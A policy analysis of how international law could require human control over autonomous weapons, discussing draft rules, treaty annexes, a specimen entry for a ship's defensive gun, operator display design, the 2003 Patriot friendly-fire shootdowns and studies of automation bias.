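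The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the US Department of Defense adopted in a 2012 directive and kept in the 2023 revision. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgement, so American policy already contains a design duty of a kind. But a commander can think hard about a strike and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall, which could satisfy the American wording but not the Panel's requirement of options for intervention. The counterattack weapon might also satisfy the American wording if a commander had judged beforehand that only enemy troops were in the area. Asaro lists the phrase with "in-the-loop" and "human oversight" as "gross terms" that cannot capture a more nuanced approach to control.

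The term "judgment" still has some merit, because an operator can have plenty of control over a weapon while exercising hardly any judgment. This happens when the operator can steer the weapon's every movement but approves its suggestions by reflex.

ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, which sets out recommendations from May 2021, calls for both bans and binding rules that keep "sufficient human control and judgement" in the use of force. With the bans, less depends on how a state interprets "sufficient", because the most unpredictable weapons would be illegal under any interpretation. A commander could meet the ICRC's demand to assess every possible strike in advance when the targets are shells in the air over a base, but hardly when a weapon returns fire at launch points that nobody yet knows.

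"Meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient" all leave the amount of control open, and replacing one with another changes little. It matters more whether the rule requires control, judgement or both, and whether it applies to individual attacks or to the use of force in general. The GGE's more recent phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", includes both but doesn't make clear when people must exercise them. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group discussed in 2025 whether the phrase allows people to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects and engages a target.

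### A specimen rule

As an illustration only, a general rule built on the Panel's requirements might read:

> States shall keep every use of force under human control. Until a weapon engages a target, the people responsible for the attack must understand the situation at the target and the state of the weapon well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and must be able to change, suspend or stop it. States shall design, acquire and use weapons in ways that make this possible.

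The draft does not mention autonomous weapons. In its 2021 report on national regulations, iPRAW defines them as weapons "without sufficient human control" over the selection and engagement of targets. Under that definition, a duty to keep autonomous weapons under sufficient human control would contradict itself. A rule on all uses of force avoids this problem, and negotiators don't have to search for a definition again. The draft includes the words "until a weapon engages a target" because nobody can recall an ordinary artillery shell after firing it, and the rule should not unintentionally outlaw artillery.

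The draft allows the mortar-shell interceptor without a separate decision for each shell, as long as the operator can see approaching aircraft and suspend fire before they come into range. Under that condition, the people responsible can judge in advance that anything on a mortar shell's path is a lawful target. For this weapon, "the situation at the target" means the airspace around the base and the ground where fragments will fall.

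An automatic counterattack fails the rule in most places. Nobody can judge from a launch point's coordinates alone whether a strike there is lawful, so a person would have to look at the place before approving the shot. An automatic counterattack might pass where the surroundings are simple and under constant watch, for instance if a ship fires back at an enemy warship on an empty sea. This seems right, since the Panel objects to firing without knowing the situation at the source, not to returning fire as such.

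The test also shows that the draft would probably make some existing weapons illegal, including Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, and most anti-vehicle mines. The CCW restricts these mines but does not ban them. They would fail the draft rule because nobody has a current view of what approaches a mine after it is laid. Drafters could exempt mines because other treaties cover them. Harpy would be harder to exempt. Its targets are military by nature, but an exemption for "radars" would invite requests to add tanks and then trucks. Countries that own such weapons would press for softer wording, perhaps by replacing "until a weapon engages" with "before activation", which would remove most of the rule's effect.

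The phrase "well enough" is the other weak point. The draft ties it to a legal judgement, which is better than using "meaningful" alone, but two armies could look at the same grainy drone picture and disagree on whether it is sufficient. Annexes and guidelines would have to make the standard more specific.

### Whether existing law already requires control

Some governments see no need for such a rule. The United States' *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), a statement to the GGE, holds that IHL does not require "human control" as such. On this view, control is one possible means to the law's aims of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The statement proposed that the GGE examine how three uses of the technology can be lawful: more accurately carrying out a commander's intention to hit a specific target, informing decisions, and selecting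 targets that the operator had not specifically intended to strike when activating the weapon.

A serious argument against compulsory human involvement is that it could lead to more civilian deaths if an autonomous function hits the intended target more reliably than a person would. iPRAW replied to this kind of reasoning in 2019 by separating two meanings of precision. A weapon that precisely hits the target someone has defined is not necessarily good at choosing the target, and the Panel asked states for examples where autonomy had improved the choice. It also pointed out that new technology often makes control easier, because operators get more frequent updates and can intervene sooner.

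McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, accepts that IHL does not explicitly state any type or degree of intervention. But he concludes that military personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever obligations they normally bear in the operation. Dahlmann and Dickow reach a similar conclusion because the human remains the legal subject. Even if engineers one day turned the legal principles into machine rules, a person would still have to make the decision, and would need sufficient control during the targeting cycle to do so. The ICRC adds that states and armed groups are abstract entities, which can apply the law only through human beings. It also quotes the GGE's 2019 report, which calls human judgement "essential" for ensuring that any use of these weapons is lawful. That report needed consensus, so the United States and Russia had both accepted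 at least that statement.

McFarland's answer seems the most convincing. The United States is right that no treaty article contains the words "human control", but someone who must cancel an unlawful attack where feasible needs some way to notice the problem and act on it. The American position is also closer to the Panel's in practice than the slogan suggests. In 2020 the United States wrote that precautions "may include" monitoring the weapon during the operation and mechanisms by which it destroys or deactivates itself. But the Panel would make understanding and intervention compulsory, and a weapon that switches itself off after an hour does not necessarily let anyone stop it sooner.

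Russia draws the opposite conclusion from the same law, arguing in a 2019 working paper that Sauer quotes that "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms" can address the concerns. If control already follows from IHL, as McFarland and the ICRC believe, one can fairly ask what a new rule would add.

Roff and Moyes give the best reply. They say that requiring compliance with the law is not enough when nobody has fixed the meaning of terms like "attack". Two armies can apply the law faithfully and reach opposite results because one thinks the attack begins at launch and the other thinks it begins when the sensors respond. As weapons cover larger areas for longer, armies will be tempted to stretch the term, which would allow more distance between the human decision and the strike. iPRAW also told delegates that national reviews of new weapons could not deal with the issue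 on their own. A new rule would at least require a person to understand the situation and be able to intervene, however governments define an attack. Governments would still argue about what "control" means.

### Too vague or too exact

States can accept a vague rule without changing anything. An army could put a person in front of a screen with a button and report that the weapon is under human control. Dahlmann and Dickow describe how assistance systems make this worse. Because there is too much data for anyone to read, software filters it and prepares the options, and the operator may have no idea what has been left out. If people cannot control the filter, Dahlmann and Dickow doubt that those people have a significant level of control. A rule that only requires a human decision somewhere in the process would not prevent this.

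A vague phrase can be useful early in a negotiation because governments can adopt it before they agree on its content. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a report for ICRAC, describe meaningful human control as a placeholder and try to give it more precise content. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that the many definitions share elements, including control of the context, understanding of the weapon and its environment, predictability, supervision and accountability. She also argues that the concept must take account of human rights law to be useful where that law governs the use of force.

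Exact rules have different problems. ICRAC wants the commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting a specific attack. Taken literally, this would forbid a lot of ordinary warfare, because people who fire artillery over a hill rarely have full awareness of the target area. Armies would either reject the rule or quietly read "full" as "reasonable", which would make the rule vague again.

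Numerical limits tend to measure the wrong thing, even though they look safer. A rule that gave every operator ten seconds to veto a strike would outlaw short-range defences against mortars, although these threaten few civilians. Ten seconds might also be far too short to make sense of a crowded street, and manufacturers would have little reason to offer more. Fixed limits on time and area have a similar flaw. iPRAW found that such a "box" can help a commander contain a weapon's effects but does not make the weapon more predictable. A drone confined to one square kilometre of a market town for one hour can still select the wrong target.

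The Panel kept its rule abstract because no single standard could cover every combination of weapon, task and surroundings. Sauer describes the Panel's two kinds of control: control by design, which needs a minimum standard of interaction between human and machine, and control in use, which commanders arrange case by case. States could therefore be fairly specific about what every weapon must provide its operator and less specific about how each operation is conducted.

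Some legal scholars prefer a strict default, under which people keep a high level of control over target selection and engagement unless states agree on an exception for a particular weapon and use. The mortar-shell interceptor would probably get an exception quickly, unlike the automatic counterattack. An advantage of this default is that whoever wants less control has to make the case for it. But if exceptions need consensus, a single government could block even a harmless one, and countries that already own weapons needing exceptions would probably demand them before signing.

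## How to write the documents that fill in the rule

A frigate's captain can't tell from a short rule on human control whether the ship's missile-defence gun may stay in automatic mode near a ferry route. The Panel wanted states to answer questions like this in further documents, which they could revise as weapons changed, without changing the rule.

### Why one text is not enough

Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, argue that no final definition of human control could suit every use of every weapon. (The three worked on the Panel's project at SWP but wrote this paper in their own names.) In their view, the right kind of control depends on the parameters of the attack, such as the permitted targets and the time allowed, on the target's surroundings, and on how operator and machine work together. These factors affect one another.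 If an attack might harm civilians and the weapon will spend days over a large area, the operator has to stay closely involved to react to surprises and revise the legal judgement. A weapon that shoots down missiles on the open sea probably needs less supervision than one that stops fighters from crossing a land border.

A single text strict enough for the border weapon would make the naval gun useless, and one loose enough for the gun would let the border weapon fire at farmers. Writing a separate rule for each weapon wouldn't solve this either, because the understanding an operator needs can vary even within one system, as iPRAW told the GGE in 2019.

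But a general requirement also causes problems when its details haven't been settled. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research in the EU, made human control a condition of funding. According to Dahlmann and colleagues, nobody had settled the criteria for checking whether a project met the condition, so it was unclear who could receive money. Meanwhile, France, Germany and Spain were developing the Future Combat Air System without having agreed on what its autonomous functions would be allowed to do.

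### What the Panel proposed

iPRAW organised its 2021 recommendations into three blocks: the challenges that a regulation should address, the human element at its core, and the elements of the legal framework. The staff's paper from April of that year is more specific about legal form. A regulation under the CCW could contain a requirement of human control in general terms, which would amount to a ban on weapons without enough of it. Collections of best practices and other non-binding documents could then cover how control relates to the operational context. Dahlmann kept this division in her 2024 sketch.

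The Panel had earlier considered relying even more heavily on soft law. In its April 2020 paper on export controls, iPRAW wrote that soft law "alongside or instead of hard law" might be the most practical way to slow the spread of autonomous targeting. One idea was a special licence for open-source software that recognises objects or faces. Users would have to document what they did with the software and keep sufficient human oversight. A commission would administer the licences, and experts would help keep the terms up to date. The Panel conceded that this would be quite hard because of how the open-source community works. A developer who wants to build a weapon could also ignore the licence.

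In its August 2021 report, iPRAW recommended that states exchange best practices on testing and evaluating weapons, on rules of engagement, and on training operators and commanders. The documents could cover the same subjects. iPRAW also found that most national regulations governed the use of autonomous weapons only implicitly, so anyone drafting a common document would have little written practice to copy, and governments might welcome a model.

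The non-binding form also had a diplomatic purpose. Dahlmann and colleagues expected the United States, Russia and probably China to refuse binding rules, and thought these states might accept softer documents. This seems optimistic in Russia's case. Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to work out the details for itself. It considered universal standards unhelpful, an objection that applies to common guidance as much as to a treaty.

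### Binding annexes and voluntary ones

The CCW already has technical annexes of both kinds. The 1996 protocol on mines bans the use of undetectable anti-personnel mines, and its annex counts a mine as detectable if it gives ordinary detection equipment a signal equivalent to that of at least eight grams of iron in one piece. The annex also covers anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. These figures bind the parties. They set results that a tester can measure and leave the method to the manufacturer.

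Putting exact figures in the annex had drawbacks. States could put off complying with them for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force, and several did, including China and Pakistan. As with the protocol itself, the parties can change the annex only by agreeing on an amendment that each state must then accept, and the figures are still those of 1996.

The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war has an annex of voluntary best practices. It covers how to record where an army fired its shells, how to warn civilians about unexploded ones, and how to manufacture and store munitions so that fewer fail. Governments can accept such an annex easily because a state that disregards it breaks no obligation.

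Human control would probably need both a binding annex and guidance. An operator's grasp of a situation can't be specified by a number, as eight grams of iron can. But some design features can be tested, such as whether the display always shows which mode the weapon is in, or whether the weapon ceases fire when the operator orders it to. States could list a few such features in a binding annex and leave staffing, training and the conduct of operations to guidance. This would match the Panel's division between control by design and control in use. It would also give manufacturers certainty about design requirements, which they need because they can't rebuild a weapon every time the guidance changes. To give the guidance some weight, the treaty could oblige states to consider it and to explain in writing when they depart from it.

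The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a binding annex need not be so hard to change. After the Novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018, the parties took about twenty months to agree to add these nerve agents to the treaty's lists of chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, because the main text bans every toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection. A treaty on human control should likewise apply its general rule to weapons that do not appear in any document. Otherwise, manufacturers would gain an advantage by building something that the drafters had not thought of.

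### Candidate contents

The most developed scheme comes from SIPRI and the ICRC, which held a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 and published the results a year later. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort the ways of exercising control by what they act on:

- **The weapon's parameters of use.** The user restricts the type of target, the task, the area and the duration, constrains the weapon's effects, and has a way to deactivate it.
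- **The environment.** The user employs the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or keeps them out for the length of the operation.
- **The interaction of human and machine.** The user supervises the weapon and intervenes where necessary.

These measures are meant to give the user "reasonable certainty" about the effects of the attack and the ability to limit them as IHL requires. Boulanin and colleagues think a combination is necessary, though the mix can vary. A commander who can be sure that a stretch of desert is empty may need to watch the weapon less closely than one who can't. Because the scheme does not refer to any particular technology, it should last longer than a list of approved sensors. Its measures on the environment are the hardest to rely on. A navy can declare a danger zone and check it by radar, but leaflets telling civilians to leave a besieged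 town do not empty it, because people there often have nowhere to go.

In a November 2019 policy note, Article 36 addressed what these documents should contain through questions that campaigners could put to governments. For instance, it asked whether the user should set the number of times a weapon may apply force in one attack, and whether a weapon that will strike certain civilian objects as well as military ones should stay out of places where the two are mixed. The most practical question may be whether users understand what else the weapon could mistake for a target. Guidance could require the manufacturer to hand over a list of known false matches. An officer who learns that a tank profile also fits some excavators can then check for building sites before launching the weapon.

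Neither scheme ranks the amounts of control. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini rank them on a scale adapted from one by ICRAC's chair, Noel Sharkey. They want states to write "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the level of control.

| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
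|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack | Against targets that people identified and mapped in advance, or in structured settings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4 | A program selects and engages, and a supervisor can override it and abort | In defence of sites or vehicles with people in them |
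| 5 | A program does everything after planning or activation | Nowhere |

Anything below level 2 would need an internationally agreed exception. Loitering, swarming and decisions based on machine learning all make a weapon less predictable, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would treat each as a reason for more human control.

The scale is easy to apply, but it records who acts rather than how well. An entry therefore has to specify the level, what the person can see and how long they have. Experts also disagree on where particular weapons belong on the scale. One example is MANTIS, a German gun system that protects military camps against rockets and mortar shells. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a supervisor with a veto over it, whereas Dahlmann and colleagues consider it under sufficient control in many contexts even when it operates without human intervention.

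### How to arrange the entries

If the documents were arranged by weapon, procurement officials would know where to look, but the arrangement would share a weakness with export controls. iPRAW found that the export control regimes it studied define their subjects by features such as weight, range and payload, which don't reveal whether a weapon selects its own targets.

Another option is to follow the weapon's life cycle. AutoPractices' *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency* has stages that run from before development, through procurement and testing, to tactical use and then reuse or retirement. This suits advice on how to organise the work, since engineers, buyers and commanders each need only their own part. But a commander also has to know what is allowed in a specific situation, which a general chapter on tactical use won't settle.

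Entries organised by task and surroundings would serve commanders best, for example "defence of a ship against missiles at sea" or "attack on armoured vehicles in open country". The drafters could add a scale for who has to authorise the operation, like the one the Canberra Working Group proposed in E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*. The greater the risk of harm, the higher the rank of the officer who must authorise the use, and the more recent the authorisation must be. The group labelled its text "Version 1.0", which is sensible for a document that will need correcting.

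States haven't agreed on which features of the context matter. According to Reaching Critical Will, the GGE's chair was still asking delegations in 2025 which specific factors should determine how much control is needed and when. Dahlmann and colleagues had proposed an answer in 2021.

### What experts agreed on in Stockholm

Delegates who debate control in the abstract tend to say that it depends on the context, and the discussion stalls. SIPRI tried to avoid this in January 2024 by giving experts specific weapons to judge. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) describes the two-day exercise. The 22 experts Bruun thanks included military lawyers, government advisers, and people from universities, civil society and the ICRC. They discussed two imaginary loitering munitions, the Alpha-100 for use against armoured vehicles and the Beta-100 for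 use against people, with variations in design and use. They considered which people and objects such weapons should never attack, whether anyone may use them where civilians are present, and how predictable, controllable and traceable they should be.

Participants seemed to agree that decisions on targets belong to humans. They also seemed to accept that states should prohibit or restrict any design or use that prevents people from exercising agency and being accountable. Bruun defines agency as the ability to reasonably anticipate and control the weapon's behaviour and effects. Participants agreed much less on types of target, environments of use and certain methods of processing data. Some of the disagreement came from different readings of IHL. In other cases, participants set limits for ethical reasons but rarely explained those reasons in depth.

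The experts thus agreed on roughly what a general rule would contain but disagreed on the subjects the further documents would have to cover. This supports separating the rule from those documents, because states could adopt the rule without first settling every dispute about targets. Most of the hard bargaining would still follow. The exercise is limited evidence, because SIPRI picked the participants and, under the Chatham House Rule, nobody was committing a government. Both weapons were also loitering munitions that search for targets, so the results are weak evidence about defensive guns, on which agreement may be easier.

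### A specimen entry for a ship's gun

A gun like Phalanx is a good first entry because many navies have one and few people want to ban it. It would fall under the GGE's working description, since a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator sets the target parameters or it only destroys objects (CCW GGE on LAWS). The illustrative entry below combines the SIPRI and ICRC measures with level 4 of the scale.

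| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Last-ditch defence of a crewed ship against incoming missiles |
| Targets | Only airborne objects whose speed and course match an attacking missile; never people, boats or crewed aircraft |
| Surroundings | Open sea; the crew blocks fire in any direction where a civilian or friendly craft is within reach of the rounds |
| Duration | Automatic mode only while the captain has reason to expect a missile attack; the captain renews the order at each change of watch |
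| Supervision | A trained operator watches throughout and has no other task |
| Information | The display shows the gun's mode, the blocked directions, and each object the gun is tracking, with the reason it counts as a missile |
| Intervention | The operator can stop the gun with one action and needs nobody's permission |
| Failure | If the sensors or the display fail, the gun stops and the operator sees a warning |
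| Record | The ship keeps the sensor data and the crew's orders after every firing |
| Validity | The entry no longer applies if the navy adds a type of target or lets the software learn during use |

An accident in February 1991 shows why the line on surroundings matters. During a missile attack in the Gulf, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metal strips that mislead radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and locked on to the chaff, and a few of its rounds hit the battleship. Nobody was hurt. Under the specimen entry, the frigate's crew would have had to block fire towards the *Missouri* beforehand. The Phalanx could not then fire at a missile that came from that direction, and ships in a formation often sail close together for protection. Some navies would call the condition unrealistic. They could propose a different one,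 but they would have to explain how it would prevent the same accident.

A sea-skimming missile may leave only seconds between detection and impact, so people exercise most of their control before the gun fires, as they do with the mortar-shell interceptor.

The entry covers one task, not everything the gun can do. Newer versions of Phalanx can also fire at small boats, which may carry fishermen or attackers. For that task the strict default would apply, and a person would have to choose the target. The entry would also stop applying in harbour, where rounds that miss the missile could land on the town. Armies that use the land version to protect bases load it with rounds that destroy themselves in flight. An entry for bases would need to require such rounds, though a ship on the open sea can do without them.

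### Treaties with more in the main text

Many campaigners would rather put the important limits in the treaty itself. The campaign group Article 36 starts with a broad category of all systems that apply force based on sensor data without a person evaluating the data or setting the time and place. Within that category, it would ban systems that use sensors to identify people as targets. It would also ban systems too complex for anyone to control meaningfully, for instance because machine learning built the target profile and the commander doesn't know what characteristics will trigger an attack, or because the profile changes after activation without a commander's approval. The rest would be legal, subject to duties on design and use.

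*New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), also combines bans with positive duties but places a general obligation to keep meaningful human control above them. That obligation would close loopholes and guide how the other provisions are interpreted. Stop Killer Robots' *Recommendations on the Normative and Operational Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which the campaign sent to the GGE's chair in 2021, proposes a legally binding instrument with the same three elements.

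Diplomats usually call a mixture of bans and duties "two-tiered", which is easy to confuse with the Panel's two layers. The tiers separate what is forbidden from what is allowed under conditions, while the layers separate a lasting rule from documents that states can revise. A treaty can have both, as the mines protocol does, with bans and duties in the main text and the figures in the annex. Bruun notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention and three of the CCW's five protocols mix prohibitions with restrictions. States use the term loosely, though, and some put limits on development in one tier and limits on use in the other.

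Technical detail can also go in the main text. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, but its definition leaves out a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic mechanisms for destroying and deactivating itself. Negotiators could write this exception into the treaty because its criteria are mostly things one can count, weigh or find in the design. A criterion such as "the operator understands the target area" could not be checked in these ways.

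Bans in the main text have the advantage of taking effect without waiting for guidance. If a treaty forbids target profiles of people, a ministry knows at once that it can't buy the Beta-100. But bans on particular designs would miss assistance systems that gradually leave the operator little to decide, which Dahlmann and colleagues call a creeping loss of control. A general rule could cover them. Article 36 also expects its duties on design and use to need broad wording, so its treaty would need further documents almost as much as the Panel's would. The best structure is probably a general rule alongside a few bans, with detailed documents below them.

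### How the documents could fail

The most likely failure is that nobody writes the documents. The GGE's eleven guiding principles are a discouraging precedent. Article 36 (2019) noted that the group had finished all but one of them in 2018 and added a single paragraph the following year. France and Germany then presented the list as a political declaration, which the campaigners criticised. A government that can describe general principles as an achievement has little reason to spend years negotiating what they mean for a loitering munition. Governments could treat a general rule on human control the same way.

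If states do write the documents, they may simply approve what armed forces already do. The countries that own autonomous weapons have the most experience with them and would supply most of the "best practices". Boulanin and colleagues recommend that new rules draw on existing practice. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that exceptions for Phalanx, MANTIS and the Israeli Iron Dome will soften opposition to a treaty. Those exceptions are reasonable, because the three systems mostly shoot at munitions in the air. The risk is that a state will next request an exception for a weapon that hunts vehicles on land, arguing mainly that it has been in service for ten years.

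The drafters could guard against this by requiring each entry to show how the weapon's use meets the general rule, and by including accidents among the practices they collect. A case in which a ship fired on its own side is at least as instructive as one in which the crew followed the manual. Entries could also expire after a fixed period. If states could not agree to renew one, the strict default would return, so the weapon's owners would have to persuade the others. Owners will dislike this and may demand permanent entries in exchange for accepting the default at all.

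States could guard against delay more simply, by adopting the rule together with its first few entries, such as those on ship defence, the protection of bases and attacks on armoured vehicles. The negotiation would take longer, but governments would know what they were agreeing to. If they couldn't agree even on the ship's gun, that would suggest they had not really agreed on the rule.

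## How to design a weapon its operator can understand

The sample entry for a ship's gun lists what the gun's display must show. A manufacturer could display all of that and still leave the operator with a false idea of what is happening.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the standard division of situational understanding into three levels, in which operators perceive what is in the area, comprehend what it means for their task, and project what will happen next. Someone supervising a loitering munition might perceive a tracked vehicle beside a barn, comprehend that the munition has selected it as a tank, and project that the strike will come in forty seconds, when a bus on the nearby road will be passing the barn. Operators need all three levels to judge civilian harm, and a camera picture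 alone supports only the first.

### What the display has to show

The munition's own camera points at the target and leaves out most of the surroundings. The display should therefore cover everything within reach of the blast, show how old each picture is, and let the operator look around easily. Puscas reports that operators in studies of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", meaning they cared where it pointed and had little interest in steering the aircraft. Designers responded with interfaces that meant operators no longer had to control the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

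The operator also has to know whether the weapon is searching, waiting for approval or already attacking by itself. Early studies of self-driving cars found that drivers crash when they think the car is more automated than it is at that moment. A weapon's operator could make the opposite mistake and wait for a request for approval when the weapon is already attacking by itself.

For each proposed target, the display should mark the object, list the sensor readings that matched the target profile, and show what the object most likely is if the match is wrong. An operator who sees that the system identified a tank from a hot engine and a long protruding part can check whether that part is a gun barrel or the arm of an excavator.

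Uncertainty is harder to show. Puscas gives the example of a display that shows an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target. The operator still doesn't know whether 87% is enough or what the other 13% stands for, and might decide differently if the display showed "13% uncertain" instead. The word "legitimate" is also a problem, because software can at most estimate how closely an object resembles a tank, and whether anyone may attack it is a legal question.

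The percentage may also cover only the last step of the targeting cycle, although errors carry over from earlier steps. If four steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 81% of the time. A figure from trials holds only where the real surroundings resemble the test data, as iPRAW pointed out in 2017. Displaying the competing possibilities and the cause of the doubt, for example "tank or excavator, front hidden by trees", would probably help more, because the operator would then know where to look.

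Signs of malfunction or intrusion include a dead sensor, two sensors that disagree, and a command that no crew member gave. A missing signal must look different from a reassuring one. Each warning should also make clear what the operator has to do, a question iPRAW raised with the GGE ("What is demanded from the operator?"). "Vehicle lost, attack suspended, find it again or cancel" does this, unlike "track quality degraded", which leaves the operator guessing.

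American policy has long covered part of this. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These requirements cover the machine but not its surroundings or the reason for choosing a target. Puscas adds that people may take "readily understandable" to mean "simple". Many specialists think a tidy screen hides a weapon's complexity from the user without reducing it.

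### Understanding outcomes rather than software

The Panel asks operators to understand the weapon's outcomes, not its software. To understand an outcome, the operator has to know which object the weapon selected, which readings led to that selection, what else could have caused the same readings, and in what conditions the weapon tends to go wrong. Understanding the software of a neural network, the kind of program behind most image recognition, would mean tracing millions of numbers through a calculation that even the developers often cannot follow.

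Boulanin and colleagues agree that users normally need only enough understanding to predict what the weapon will do in the circumstances. But when a complex system fails, people without deeper knowledge experience what engineers call automation surprise, which has played a part in numerous plane crashes. Operators therefore need a rough but correct idea of how the weapon works, and especially of its weaknesses. One expert told Puscas that engineers often like to show where a system works best and find it difficult to be open about where it doesn't.

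Software that keeps learning after delivery makes a weapon much harder to understand, because the weapon no longer behaves as it did when the crew trained on it. The sensible course is to freeze the software before use, which iPRAW describes as by far the most common practice.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failure of such a design involved the Patriot missile system in the Iraq war. Two people sat at a battery's consoles. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identified the tracks on the screen and decided whether to engage, and an assistant helped with information and fired the missile. The screen showed the computers' conclusions as icons (MIT Technology Review).

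In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

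The crew could know very little in that minute. The software had applied the missile symbol because the Tornado's flight path fitted its criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider air picture. Their encrypted IFF query worked, but they had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used.

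The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning. The airmen did not know that their aircraft was sending no IFF reply, which the battery took as a sign of an enemy. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry's findings recommended a cockpit warning for every way the IFF can fail. The inquiry also found that if the battery's crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

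Sources disagree about the time. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure seems more reliable because the inquiry had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements, though Hawley may be counting only the last part of the engagement.

The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder (DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. A designer can learn more from the British list, because the transponder's failure was not unusual. The Defense Science Board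 (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many earlier exercises.

On 2 April, a battery mistook an American F/A-18 over central Iraq for an Iraqi missile, and the pilot died. The battery had notified its headquarters, which, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, also designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Confirmation from a headquarters adds little if it relies on the same false track as the battery.

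Both crews worked with a system built for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mislabelled one flight in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missile symbols alongside nine real ones, so more than four in five would have been wrong. The real error rate was far lower, yet two of the eleven American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. An operator who hears that the software is "99.9% accurate" cannot work out how often a missile symbol will be wrong without knowing how rare real missiles are.

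Hawley traces the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army's specialists had kept checking controls and symbols, and did not warn that automation was turning operators into supervisors. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had weakened.

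Better software did not solve the problem quickly. When the Army tested an upgrade and a new command post in 2006, Hawley's team again saw friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks. Friendly fire still happens with other systems. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on its carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the causes as numerous and partly systemic.

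### Why people approve mistakes

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists three ways in which a controller's awareness fails: ignorance of the system, too little knowledge of the surroundings, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence. The Patriot crews suffered from all three. Better displays and accurate manuals can do a lot to reduce the first two, but automation bias is harder to correct.

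Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people use a computer's advice in a 1999 study with students in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments, which were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without a computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, about two thirds of the students followed the recommendation, even though the instruments contradicted it.

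In a more military experiment, published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and his colleagues at the University of California, Merced, briefly showed more than 500 people pictures marked as enemies or civilians. The participants had to recall whether a particular picture had been marked as an enemy or a civilian, and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

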